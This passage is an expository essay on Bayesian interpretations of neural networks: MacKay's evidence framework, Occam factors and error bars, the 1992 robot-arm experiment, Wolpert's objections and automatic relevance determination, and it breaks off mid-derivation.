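# Bayesian interpretations of neural networks in the Cambridge tradition, and what they explain about learned functions

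## Learning a network's weights as statistical inference

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means searching for weights that bring the function's outputs close to a set of examples. A Bayesian interpretation treats that search as statistical inference. Every setting of the weights has a probability before training, and the examples change those probabilities by Bayes' rule. The trained network's weights are at or near the most probable setting. The physicist David MacKay developed this interpretation for neural networks around 1991, using methods that Stephen Gull and John Skilling had developed at Cambridge, largely for reconstructing images. Cambridge has been one of the main centres for this approach since.

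Ordinary training produces a single network and a measure of how well it fits the training data. The user still has to guess how complex the network should be and how far to trust its output for inputs unlike the training examples. MacKay claimed that, under stated assumptions, one can use probability theory to infer both from the training data alone. Whether probability theory also explains what a network has learned depends largely on what one wants explained.

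### Squared error and weight decay as probabilities

Take a network with one input x and one output y, and between them a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through the S-shaped function tanh. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values plus another constant:

y(x; w) = b + Σ_j v_j tanh(u_j x + c_j)

The vector w contains all the adjustable numbers u, c, v and b. In *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) gives a toy example in which such a network is fitted to 30 noisy points from the curve 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The network has four hidden units, and so thirteen adjustable numbers.

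The usual measure of fit is the squared error over the N examples, where t_n is the target value observed at input x_n:

E_D(w) = ½ Σ_n (y(x_n; w) − t_n)²

A flexible network that minimises E_D alone tends to bend itself around the noise. Practitioners therefore add a penalty on large weights, E_W(w) = ½ Σ_i w_i², and minimise the combination

M(w) = αE_W(w) + βE_D(w).

The penalty is called weight decay because, at each training step, it shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. Where the minimum lies depends only on the ratio of α to β. The conventional way to choose this ratio is to try several values and keep the one that does best on data held back from training.

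The Bayesian reading of M needs two assumptions. The first concerns the noise. Suppose each target equals the network's output plus a random error from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance 1/β. The probability density of one target is then proportional to exp(−(β/2)(y(x_n; w) − t_n)²). If the errors are independent, the densities for the N examples multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

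P(D | w, β) = exp(−βE_D(w)) / Z_D

This is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed data D. The constant Z_D = (2π/β)^(N/2) makes the distribution integrate to one.

The other assumption concerns the weights before any data arrive. Suppose each of the k weights comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α. Multiplying again gives the prior:

P(w | α) = exp(−αE_W(w)) / Z_W, with Z_W = (2π/α)^(k/2)

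Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood by prior and divides by a constant that does not depend on w. The result is the posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights once the data are in:

P(w | D, α, β) ∝ exp(−βE_D(w)) × exp(−αE_W(w)) = exp(−M(w))

Since exp(−M) is largest where M is smallest, the weights that minimise M are the most probable weights, w_MP. Training with squared error and weight decay therefore already finds them.

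The training procedure is unchanged, but its parts now represent assumptions that one can dispute. Using squared error means assuming Gaussian noise, and using weight decay means assuming that some functions are more plausible than others. The hyperparameters α and β set the prior and the noise level, respectively. If the targets are lengths in metres and the instrument errs by about ten centimetres, β should be near 100.

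So far, this is mostly a redescription. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay acknowledged that Bayesian and other methods often give similar results when fitting a given model. He later warned in a textbook chapter, *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003), that the peak of a posterior, here the most probable weights w_MP, has no fundamental status, because rewriting the model in terms of, say, the logarithm of a parameter moves the peak. The most probable weights summarize the posterior well only where it clusters tightly around them.

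### Comparing models by their evidence

The larger gain comes from using Bayes' rule a second time. Let H stand for a whole model: the architecture, the noise assumption and the prior. For weights given a model, the rule is

P(w | D, H) = P(D | w, H) P(w | H) / P(D | H),

and for models given data it is

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) P(H).

The quantity P(D | H) appears in both. In the upper formula it is the dull constant in the denominator. In the lower one it carries everything the data contribute to the choice between models. MacKay calls it the evidence, and statisticians also call it the marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model gives to the training data, averaged over the prior:

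P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

Two networks with the same architecture but different weight-decay constants α have different priors, so they count as different models here, and the evidence can rank values of α as well as numbers of hidden units.

The evidence penalises flexible models even though its formula contains no explicit penalty for flexibility. Each model has a total probability of one to spread over all possible data sets, so a model that can fit almost anything gives little probability to the data set actually observed. MacKay illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One rule that fits is "add 4". Another replaces each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which reproduces the sequence exactly and continues it with −19.9. Suppose the first theory is "start somewhere and add n", where the starting number and n can be any integers from −50 to 50. It gives the observed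 sequence a probability of (1/101)², about one in ten thousand. Suppose the second is a cubic rule of the same form with three unknown fractions, each with a numerator between −50 and 50 and a denominator between 1 and 50. It gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Both theories fit perfectly, but with equal prior probabilities, the data favour the arithmetic progression by about forty million to one.

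For a model with one continuous parameter w, a rough calculation isolates the penalty. Suppose the integrand P(D | w, H) P(w | H) has a single sharp peak at w_MP, of width Δw. The area under a peak is about its height times its width, so

P(D | H) ≈ P(D | w_MP, H) × P(w_MP | H) Δw.

Suppose also that the prior was uniform over an interval of width Δ⁰w. Its height is then 1/Δ⁰w everywhere in the interval, and

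evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (Δw / Δ⁰w).

The ratio in brackets is the Occam factor, a term MacKay takes from Gull. It is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data, and is usually well below one.

Suppose a richer model adds a parameter w to a simpler one, with a prior width of 10, and the data narrow the uncertainty in w to a width of 0.1. The Occam factor is 0.1/10 = 0.01. If the models share all their other parameters, and these are equally well determined in both, the richer model's best fit must make the data more than 100 times as probable as the simpler model's best fit for its evidence to be higher. With Gaussian noise, a factor of 100 in likelihood corresponds to a fall of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 in βE_D, or about 9.2 in the sum of squared residuals measured in units of the noise variance. A well-determined parameter that fits only noise typically lowers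 that sum by about 1, far less than the 9.2 required.

Widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 with the same data barely changes the posterior for w or the richer model's predictions, but it lowers that model's Occam factor to 0.0001 and raises the improvement it needs to a factor of 10,000. The evidence is far more sensitive to the width of a prior than the fitted function is. An infinitely wide prior would reduce any model's evidence to zero whatever the data, so MacKay insists on proper priors, which integrate to one, for model comparison. He accepts this dependence on assumptions because he thinks all inference requires them. He also expects the details of the prior to matter less as problems grow larger, but that is easier to justify for a few interpretable parameters than for thousands of weights about which nobody has a considered opinion.

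A hypothesis with high evidence can still be improbable if its prior is low. E. T. Jaynes, a physicist and leading advocate of Bayesian methods, invented the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, under which the data had to be exactly the data that occurred, so its evidence is enormous. MacKay replies that Sure Thing belongs to an immense family of similar hypotheses, one for every possible data set, so the prior P(H) for each must be correspondingly tiny.

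Nor is the evidence a direct measure of how well a trained network will predict. One can write its logarithm as a running score over the examples in sequence:

log P(D | H) = Σ_n log P(t_n | all targets before t_n, H)

Each term records how well the model predicts the next target from the earlier ones. Leave-one-out cross-validation repeatedly hides one example and predicts it from the rest, so it measures only the last term, averaged over different orderings. The evidence also includes the early terms, where the model has almost no data and a vague prior greatly lowers its score. Two models can therefore differ greatly in evidence but predict about equally well once they have most of the data. MacKay acknowledged this gap in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, a short 1991 conference paper. He wrote that the real aim is to know how well a model will generalise, and that he had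 found a surprisingly good correlation between generalisation and the evidence but no theory connecting them.

### The Laplace approximation and error bars

For a network the integral over weights has no exact solution. MacKay's way round this is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior near its peak by a Gaussian. At w_MP the slope of M is zero, so the leading terms of a Taylor expansion are

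M(w) ≈ M(w_MP) + ½ (w − w_MP)ᵀ A (w − w_MP).

Here A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the weights, which describes how sharply M curves upwards in each direction. Substituting this expression into exp(−M) gives a Gaussian centred on w_MP with covariance matrix A⁻¹. The posterior is narrow in directions where M rises steeply, because a small change to the weights worsens the fit or increases the penalty, and wide where M is nearly flat. The data and the prior both contribute to the curvature, and comparing their contributions gives the effective number of parameters, which counts the directions determined by the data rather than the prior.

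The same matrix gives the Occam factor, which for k weights is P(w_MP | H) × (2π)^(k/2) / √(det A). With one weight, the "width" in the earlier example is √(2π) times the standard deviation of the posterior, so a width of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04. Once the Hessian is available, computing the evidence takes little more work than computing the error bars.

Getting from uncertain weights to an uncertain prediction takes one more step. Let g be the gradient of the network's output at a new input x with respect to the weights, a list of how far the output would move if each weight moved a little. Bishop assumes that the output changes roughly linearly with the weights across the width of the posterior, and obtains a Gaussian prediction centred on y(x; w_MP) with variance

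σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g.

The 1/β term is the variance of the noise in the targets, which more training data cannot reduce. The other term is the variance that uncertainty about the weights adds at this input. A weight with a posterior standard deviation of 0.04, uncorrelated with the other weights, adds (5 × 0.04)² = 0.04 to the variance at an input where the output changes by five units per unit change in the weight. It adds almost nothing at an input where the output barely depends on that weight. In Bishop's sine-curve example, the error bars widen where the data are sparse.

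One of the two approximations behind those error bars treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian. Bishop partly justifies this with a theorem that, under very general conditions, a posterior tends to a Gaussian as the number of data points goes to infinity, but his main motive is that a Gaussian makes the algebra tractable. A network's posterior has more than one peak, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, as does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit along with the unit's constant term. With four hidden tanh units, each solution has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 equivalent settings of the weights. MacKay accounts for these copies by multiplying the estimated evidence by their number. Peaks that correspond to different functions are harder to deal with, because a Gaussian around one of them misses the others.

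### From Jeffreys to the Cambridge groups

Comparing models by their evidence goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who set out the method in 1939 and used it to judge, for example, whether measurements justified an additional parameter. In the late 1980s, Gull and Skilling developed it into a practical method for setting noise levels and regularisation constants such as α. MacKay credits Gull and Skilling with the framework.

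The move to neural networks took place in California. MacKay's thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), is a Caltech dissertation, defended in December 1991 before a committee under John Hopfield. His papers from that year list Caltech as his institution and Darwin College, Cambridge, as his present address. From 1992 he worked at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, according to his biographical page, *David Mackay*. The ideas came from Cambridge and later settled there, but the label "Cambridge tradition" is slightly inaccurate for the years between.

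Researchers outside Cambridge also contributed. In Toronto, Radford Neal replaced the Gaussian approximation with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. His *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* builds on a 1992 report on training networks this way and a 1994 report on priors for infinitely large networks. Christopher Williams, at Aston University in Birmingham, where Bishop also worked, studied the link between infinitely large networks and Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005), written at the Gatsby Unit in London, computed for a toy problem the comparison of simple and complex models that MacKay's thesis had only sketched. Zoubin Ghahramani later led one of several groups in Cambridge's engineering department that continued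 this approach into the deep learning era.

### What there is to explain about a learned function

People who ask for an explanation of a trained network may want quite different things, and the Bayesian apparatus bears on them unequally.

A reader may want to know why training produced this function when others fit the examples equally well. The same question arises for the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which a cubic rule fits only after a great deal of tuning. In both cases, the answer comes from the prior and the evidence. It depends on the stated assumptions and leaves out the history of the training run. An optimiser that stops early, or settles in a local minimum of M when a lower one exists, may end at a function that the posterior does not favour.

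The size of the weights leading from an input suggests how much that input matters. A prior with a separate weight-decay constant for each input lets us infer its relevance, because the data can then drive the weights from an irrelevant input towards zero. Relevance here means usefulness for prediction within the model, which is weaker than causal influence in the world.

Under the noise assumption above, the likelihood is a product with one factor per training example, so one can measure an example's influence by removing its factor and seeing how far the posterior moves. MacKay's thesis considers a related question, how much one would expect to learn from a measurement not yet made, as a way to choose which data to gather next.

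The variance formula helps explain why a particular prediction is uncertain or wrong by separating noisy targets from poorly determined weights. More examples help determine the weights but don't reduce the noise. Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, also lists uncertainty about the model's structure, including whether a neural network is appropriate at all and, if so, how many layers it should have. For networks that sort inputs into classes, MacKay's *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992) averages over the posterior instead of using the single most probable network. This makes overconfident class probabilities less extreme where the weights are uncertain, and it improved performance.

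Error bars depend on the model being correct, so they don't account for errors that come from a false assumption. One of the data sets in *Bayesian Interpolation* contains a point far from the smooth curve that the model fits, but the error bars do not widen there, because if the smooth model were correct, that point would be an improbable outlier. A network can thus be confidently wrong even when its error bars are computed as the theory prescribes. A poor match between the evidence and performance on fresh data suggests a bad assumption, but does not identify which one failed. In the abstract of *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay lists help in detecting poor assumptions among the benefits of the approach.

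Finally, the posterior over weights gives almost no information about what each hidden unit responds to or how the units combine to produce the output. It assigns a probability to each setting of the weights, whether there are thirteen or thirteen billion, but does not describe what those weights do together. Bishop's small network has 384 equivalent settings, so "the third hidden unit" has no fixed meaning. Settings that are not just relabellings of each other can also produce almost the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so a prediction averaged over all of them has no single set of internal steps to describe.

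## The robot-arm experiment of 1992: choosing a prior by its evidence

Training with weight decay requires a value for α, and calculating error bars also requires one for β. In 1992, MacKay set both by evidence maximisation, choosing the values with the highest evidence on the training data. He tried the method on about a hundred networks that learned to calculate the hand position of a simulated robot arm. At first, the evidence was a poor guide to which networks would predict well. MacKay traced the failure to an assumption in his prior, and after he changed the prior, the evidence became a useful guide. A critic soon questioned whether it was legitimate to change the prior in this way.

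### Setting α and β from the training data

Under the Laplace approximation, the log evidence for a pair of values α and β is

log P(D | α, β) = −αE_W − βE_D − ½ log det A + (k/2) log α + (N/2) log β − (N/2) log 2π

Here E_W and E_D are evaluated at the most probable weights, k is the number of weights and N is the number of target values. With a small α the network can fit the data closely, but the term (k/2) log α is very negative because the prior spreads its probability over a wide range of weights. With a large α the weights shrink towards zero and E_D rises. The best α lies between these extremes.

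To find it, let λ_1, …, λ_k be the curvatures of βE_D along k perpendicular directions in weight space (the eigenvalues of its Hessian). Weight decay adds α to the curvature in every direction, so det A is the product of the terms λ_i + α. The most probable weights shift a little when α changes, but M is at its minimum there, so the shift has no first-order effect. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

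2αE_W = k − Σ_i α/(λ_i + α) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + α) = γ

and the same step for β gives

2βE_D = N − γ.

γ is the effective number of parameters. Each direction in weight space contributes a number between zero and one, equal to the curvature that comes from the data divided by the sum of that curvature and α. Suppose a network has three weights, with curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, and α is 1. The contributions are 100/101 ≈ 0.99, 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, so γ ≈ 1.99. In effect the data determine two of the three parameters and the prior determines the other. If E_D is quadratic, weight decay multiplies the best-fitting value of each weight by the same fraction, so the weight with curvature 100 keeps 99% of that value and the weight with curvature 0.1 keeps only 9%.

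Both conditions estimate a variance. The condition on α gives the variance of the weights as 1/α = Σw²/γ. Dividing by k instead of γ would make this estimate too small, because weight decay has pushed the poorly determined weights nearly to zero whatever their true scale. The condition on β gives the noise variance as 1/β = Σ(y − t)²/(N − γ). MacKay compares this with the two standard-deviation buttons on a calculator, which divide by N and N − 1. Each parameter that the data determine also fits some of the noise, typically lowering the total squared error by one noise variance, so the leftover errors understate the noise. An older rule, the discrepancy principle, adjusts the fit until 2βE_D equals N and so does not correct for this reduction.

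The two conditions don't give α and β directly, because γ and the most probable weights depend on both. MacKay therefore alternates between training and re-estimation:

1. Choose starting values of α and β, and train the network until M is near a minimum.
2. Compute the Hessian at that point, find the curvatures λ_i and add up γ.
3. Replace α with γ/(2E_W) and β with (N − γ)/(2E_D).
4. Train again from the current weights with the new values, and repeat until α and β stop changing.

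In the three-weight example, suppose the squared weights add up to 4. The new α is 1.99/4 ≈ 0.50. Weight decay is now half as strong, so the direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.17 to γ instead of 0.09, and if β stays the same, γ rises to about 2.11. With more training the weights will grow a little, and the next correction will usually be smaller. A version of the procedure that needs less computation skips the Hessian and uses k in place of γ.

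The data determine α more precisely when γ is large. The uncertainty in log α is about √(2/γ), so α is known only to within a factor of about 2.7 with two effective parameters, and to within about 20% with 50. These formulas are exact for models that are linear in their weights. In a network, the curvatures change as the weights move, and the derivation does not include this change.

One can also use the evidence to compare priors that differ in form. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay fitted splines to a data set with sharp bends, under several priors that penalised rapid oscillation to different degrees. The log evidence was −5.6 for the best prior and −13.2 for ordinary cubic splines, so the data were about 2,000 times as probable under the best prior. On a smoother data set the ranking moved towards stiffer splines, as one would hope. MacKay treated each prior as a hypothesis about the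 world, to keep or discard according to its evidence, and he treated networks the same way.

### A two-joint arm

The arm has two joints. A network receives the joint angles θ₁ and θ₂ and has to output the two coordinates of the hand:

y₁ = 2.0 cos θ₁ + 1.3 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y₂ = 2.0 sin θ₁ + 1.3 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The constants 2.0 and 1.3 are the lengths of the upper arm and the forearm. MacKay generated 200 training pairs and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate, so the correct value of β was 1/0.05² = 400. He generated separate test data in the same way. Because he had added the noise himself, he knew the noise model was right, which left fewer possible causes to check when something later went wrong.

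The networks had a single layer of tanh hidden units and differed in the number of those units and in their random initial weights. A network with H hidden units has 5H + 2 adjustable numbers: two weights and a constant into each hidden unit, two weights out of it, and a constant for each of the two outputs.

In his 1991 conference paper, MacKay plotted test error against training error for a hundred networks trained on one interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not generalise best, so training error could not be used to choose a network. The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units, which have 52 to 62 adjustable parameters and were fitted to 400 target values.

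MacKay did not see this peak as an argument for small networks, at least later. In a message to the statistician Andrew Gelman, printed in the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he agreed that one should use models "the size of a house" and harshly criticised anyone who favours simpler models for arbitrary reasons. He claimed that Occam's razor operates inside a large model anyway, for example through a hyperparameter that controls how wiggly a function with infinitely many parameters is likely to be. Whether more units lower the evidence therefore depends on the prior. When MacKay fitted curves as sums of many identical bumps of fixed width, adding bumps beyond a certain density did not lower the evidence, because the extra bumps allowed no significantly new curves.

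### A failed prediction and its cause

MacKay's first networks used the same α for every weight. In these networks, evidence correlated poorly with test error, and solutions that did well on the test data did not reliably have high evidence. He called this a failure of Bayesian prediction.

Such a failure could have several causes other than a fault in the prior. Test error is noisy unless the test set is large, and it measures only a single network. Two models can also differ in evidence yet predict equally well, as with the widened prior earlier. The program might also be miscalculating the evidence. MacKay describes a way to check for this by generating many artificial data sets from one of the models and using them to compare it with a rival. Averaged over such data sets, the log evidence of the true model cannot be lower than that of any other fixed model, so a program that systematically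 ranks the rival higher must contain an error.

In the arm experiment, MacKay blamed the shared α. Weight decay with one constant amounts to assuming that all the weights have the same typical size. He pointed out that this assumption is inconsistent, because the size of a weight depends on the units of the quantities it connects. Suppose the hand's coordinates are converted from metres to centimetres. To represent the same movement, every weight into the outputs must become 100 times as large, while the weights into the hidden units stay the same. The ratio between the two layers' weights therefore depends partly on the units, and a prior that fixes this ratio in advance treats the same arm differently when the units change.

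As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose that in metres the squared weights add up to 50 in each layer, and that γ is 40. The most probable α is then 40/100 = 0.4, which gives a typical weight of about 1.6. For the same arm measured in centimetres, the squared output weights add up to 500,000. If γ stays near 40, α falls to about 0.00008, and the prior now allows typical weights of about 110 in both layers. That is reasonable for the output layer, but the weights into the hidden units are almost unrestrained, so those units can become sharp steps that fit noise.

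MacKay's new prior had three constants, one for the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, one for the hidden units' biases, and one for all the weights and biases leading into the outputs. The algorithm barely changes. Each group c has its own share γ_c of the effective parameters and its own condition 2α_cE_c = γ_c, where α_c is the group's constant and E_c is half the sum of its squared parameters. Each of the two added constants brings an Occam factor that lowers the evidence. If a constant can range over a factor of 1,000 and its group has 20 effective parameters, the Occam factor is √(4π/20)/ln 1000, or about one ninth. Two such factors together lower the evidence by a factor of about 80.

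The new prior raised the evidence by far more than that. It also restored the correlation between the evidence and test error, which MacKay described as extremely good in his results for the hundred networks. The original prior had been a bad description of networks that compute arm positions, so the evidence calculated under it had ranked the networks badly.

This explains an error by tracing it to an unjustified assumption. A model with a stated prior implies that networks with higher evidence will tend to do better on new data. When that prediction fails, one can look through the written assumptions for one that has no justification, replace it and see whether the prediction now succeeds. MacKay described a precedent from image reconstruction, where work on one popular method stalled for years because nobody used the Bayesian choice of α. When Gull did use it, the pictures were poor enough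 to show that the prior was wrong, and the search for a new prior led to much better pictures.

MacKay also argued that someone who judged networks by test error alone would never have learned this. That person would have tried many values of α, kept the network with the lowest test error, and had no reason to suspect the prior. This seems right, but the evidence deserves only part of the credit. The low correlation showed that some assumption was wrong, and the argument about units identified which one. That argument uses no data or probabilities, so someone could have made it before training any networks. MacKay acknowledged this, writing that Bayes' rule does not provide a way to invent models. The faulty prior also explains only why the evidence ranked the networks badly, not what any one of them computes in its hidden units.

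### Wolpert's objections

Within a year, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute criticized the method in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*. He granted that it often gives reasonable results, but argued that it was a bad approximation to an exact calculation that was easier to do, and that MacKay's experiments did little to support it.

The exact calculation starts from the fact that α is unknown. The rules of probability then require one to average over all its values, weighted by their own prior, and not to pick the best one. If every value of α from zero to infinity is equally probable, the average has a simple form:

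P(w) = ∫ P(w | α) P(α) dα ∝ E_W^−(k/2 + 1)

This expression is infinite where all the weights are zero. The likelihood of zero weights is small but not zero, so when the noise level is known, the exact posterior also peaks there. The most probable network therefore outputs zero for every input, whatever the data. Wolpert agreed that this is a silly answer and blamed MacKay's choice of prior for α. But it is the correct answer under that prior, so whatever weights evidence maximisation produces must be "in toto approximation error". A large upper limit on α would leave a finite peak very close to zero, with much the same result.

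MacKay specified a prior that is flat over log α rather than over α. The objection still applies, because the exponent only changes from k/2 + 1 to k/2 and the peak at zero remains.

MacKay replied in 1996 in *Hyperparameters*, conceding that the true posterior typically has a spike at zero weights but denying that the spike matters. In many dimensions, the region where probability density is highest usually contains almost none of the probability. For a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of one in each, the density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6. Yet nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell at about that distance, because the shell has far more volume than the region near the centre. A prediction is an average weighted by probability, so it depends almost entirely on the shell.

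He illustrated the danger of relying on the peak with imaginary widgets, each with a property called wibble. Measurements of four widgets, with a noise level of one, give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The true wibbles come from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance 1/α. Evidence maximisation gives α = 0.124 and estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5, with error bars of 0.9. Averaging over α first and then finding the peak of the exact posterior gives almost the same estimates. Now suppose there are four more widgets that have not been measured. They should not affect the estimates for the measured ones, and under evidence maximisation they don't, because an unmeasured widget has λ = 0 and adds nothing to γ. The peak of the exact posterior, however, moves to ±0.040 and ±0.035, with error bars of only 0.11, which would make it almost certain that widgets measured at around 3 have wibbles close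 to zero.

The cause is the same substitution of k for γ that appears in the version of the algorithm that needs less computation. Wolpert noted that in his exact formula, the balance between fitting the data and shrinking the weights depends only on the number of weights and the number of examples. He presented this as informative because it implies a stronger penalty for larger networks. The widget example shows that the formula also counts parameters about which the data contain no information. Networks usually have many such parameters, so the example is fair.

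MacKay has the better case on this objection if the goal is prediction. The earlier warning that a posterior's peak has no fundamental status applies as much to Wolpert's peak at zero as to MacKay's w_MP. But the peak at zero is harmless only if α has an upper limit, as it does in MacKay's widget calculation. As α grows, the evidence levels off at the likelihood of the all-zero network instead of falling to zero, so a flat prior with no upper limit puts an infinite amount of probability near zero weights.

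A rough calculation suggests that almost any limit would do for the robot arm. The hand is typically about two units from the shoulder, so a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of about 4 on each of 200 examples. With β = 400, its βE_D is about 160,000, compared with a couple of hundred for a good network. The spike would matter only if the limit allowed values of α with tens of thousands of digits. MacKay cites Gull's observation that the critical limit often has a bizarre magnitude. With weak data, the margin would be much smaller.

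Wolpert also objected to the claim that one can use the data to choose among priors. Once one has averaged over α, the prior P(w) is a fixed function that someone chose before seeing the data. Evidence maximisation replaces it with a different function for each data set, and Wolpert proved that the replacement is never exactly right unless α was known from the start. In his view, the method still depends on subjective assumptions.

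MacKay had raised this worry himself. He recalled being discontented when he first heard the method explained, because it sounded like choosing the prior after the data had arrived. He answered that the real prior is the whole collection of priors for different values of α, and that using only the most probable one is a good approximation when the evidence has a sharp peak. Learning α from the data is ordinary inference about an unknown quantity. Wolpert and MacKay agree about the mathematics on this point, and Wolpert objects mainly to how MacKay described it.

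The objection has more force against the change from one scale to three. MacKay's original collection did not include the three-scale prior, which he added because the original had failed. He also defended this change, saying that inference is open-ended and that new hypotheses may join the comparison at any time. One can compute the evidence for a prior added later as fairly as for any other. But no calculation includes the priors that nobody thought of, and someone who invents enough priors after seeing the data will eventually find one that fits by luck. The argument about units is the best defence here because it gives a reason to prefer three scales regardless of the results.

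Of Wolpert's criticisms, the one about the test set holds up best. MacKay noticed the poor correlation by looking at the test errors, changed the prior, and then reported a good correlation using the same kind of measurement. Wolpert wrote that MacKay should have used a separate validation set to guide the change and kept the test set for a final check. Because he did not, the restored correlation only weakly confirms his diagnosis. The arm was simulated, so he could easily have generated new positions for an independent check. The criticism does not apply in the same way to the rise in evidence, because the evidence is calculated from the training data alone.

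MacKay then asked why, if one accepts that performance on a validation set indicates performance on new data, one should not use it to set α and β directly, by cross-validation. Elsewhere he gave four reasons to prefer the evidence. It leaves all the data available for training, one can update the constants during training, it is less noisy than an error measured on held-out examples, and one can compute its gradient and so adjust many constants at once. The last reason is probably the most important, because trying ten values for each of three constants takes a thousand training runs, and such a search becomes hopeless for automatic relevance determination, which gives every input its own constant.

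Wolpert doubted that a precise estimate of α was worth much. In MacKay's interpolation example, the evidence gave α = 2.5, with a range of 1.3 to 5.0. MacKay presented this as an advantage over test sets, since two large test sets had disagreed about the best value by more than that range. Wolpert noted that, on the same graph, the test error hardly changed over an interval of three orders of magnitude around 2.5. If almost any value works, choosing a good one is not a hard test of the method. Both readings of the graph are correct, but for that data set Wolpert's is more relevant to anyone who only wants predictions.

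Finally, Wolpert complained that nobody had worked out when the approximation is valid. MacKay's reply partly answered this. For linear models with Gaussian noise, he showed that if the evidence for log α has a single sharp peak, fixing α at the peak shifts most predictions by a small fraction of their error bars, of the order of 1/√γ. The exception is a single direction in weight space along which the error bars are too narrow. He thought γ of about 3 was often enough. *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999), a journal version, kept the conclusion that the predictive error is negligible under straightforward conditions.

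One of those conditions is that the data must not be grossly at variance with the prior. The first round of the arm experiment used a bad prior, so the guarantee is least certain to hold there, although that is where it would be useful. The proof also does not cover networks, which MacKay expected to behave similarly but did not show. He agreed that the ideal would be to integrate over the weights and hyperparameters together. Sampling methods like Neal's come close to this for predictions, but at the time they made the evidence hard to compute.

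### An outside test on minced pork

An early test of MacKay's method on real data came from the Danish Meat Research Institute in Roskilde. In *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, Thodberg used the method to calibrate an instrument that measures the fat content of minced pork by shining near-infrared light through it and recording how much is absorbed at 100 wavelengths. He reduced the 100 readings to ten numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of readings that vary most between samples, and fed these to networks with one to eight hidden units. His prior, like MacKay's corrected one, had three weight-decay constants, but he grouped the weights differently because his networks also had direct connections from inputs to outputs.

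Networks with higher evidence tended to have lower test error. Since Thodberg began with separate scales and real spectra, this result does not depend on MacKay's change of prior or on simulated noise. However, it is a correlation on a single data set, and test error varied considerably among networks with similar evidence.

Several networks had nearly the highest evidence but made different predictions. In principle, one should average these predictions, weighting each by its network's evidence. Thodberg judged his evidence values too inaccurate for this, mainly because of the Gaussian approximation, which MacKay had considered good only with at least three training examples per weight. (A robot-arm network with twelve hidden units just meets this condition, with 62 weights for 200 examples.) Thodberg therefore averaged the predictions of the 12 networks with three hidden units and a log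 evidence above −270, weighting them equally. This committee's error was 6% lower than the average error of its members and 21% lower than that of a non-Bayesian analysis that used early stopping to prevent overfitting.

Together, the two percentages imply that the committee members were on average about 16% better than the early-stopping analysis, even before their predictions were averaged. Averaging several networks usually helps whether or not the method is Bayesian, so the 16% is the fairer measure of what weight decay and selection by evidence contributed. The committee also improved the error bars, because Thodberg added the disagreement among members to the variance to partly correct for the peaks that a single Gaussian misses.

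He then tested whether removing connections from a trained network would help. Pruning tends to raise the evidence because it reduces the number of weights, but the choice of connections to remove is fitted to the data, so the evidence must include an Occam factor for that choice. For networks with six hidden units, pruning slightly lowered the evidence and slightly increased the test error. On artificial data from a network with few connections, the pruned networks had higher evidence and were better models.

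It is impossible to tell in either case how close the model was to the true relationship in the pork data. In *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule*, Marion and Saad later calculated for a simple linear model that evidence maximisation stops being optimal when the model cannot represent the true rule, but that even large departures typically raised the error by only a few per cent.

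## The energy prediction competition of 1993: inferring which inputs matter

The robot-arm networks had two inputs, both joint angles that obviously mattered, but usually nobody knows in advance which measurements will help a prediction. In December 1992 the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers opened a competition to predict a building's hourly energy use from the weather. MacKay entered networks with about 25 inputs, many of them speculative. He gave each input its own weight-decay constant and set the constants by evidence maximisation, so that a useless input would have almost no effect. He won easily, but the scores are weaker evidence that the separate constants were the reason, and later tests showed that such constants rank inputs poorly.

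### One decay constant per input

A useless input worsens a network's predictions because, in any finite data set, it correlates with the target by chance, and the network fits that correlation. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the resulting weights but, as MacKay explained in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, does not set them to zero. Increasing the single decay constant would also shrink the weights on useful inputs.

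Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which MacKay developed with Neal, gives the weights from each input i to the hidden units a Gaussian prior with a separate variance, 1/α_i, for each input. The hidden units' biases and the weights into the output have their own constants, as in the corrected robot-arm prior.

A linear model with a single weight shows why evidence maximisation raises the constant of a useless input. Let ŵ be the best-fitting weight without any prior, and s its standard error. Under the prior, the true weight has variance 1/α, and the estimate scatters around the true weight with variance s². The model therefore predicts that ŵ has variance 1/α + s², and the evidence is highest when this matches the observed ŵ²:

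1/α = ŵ² − s²

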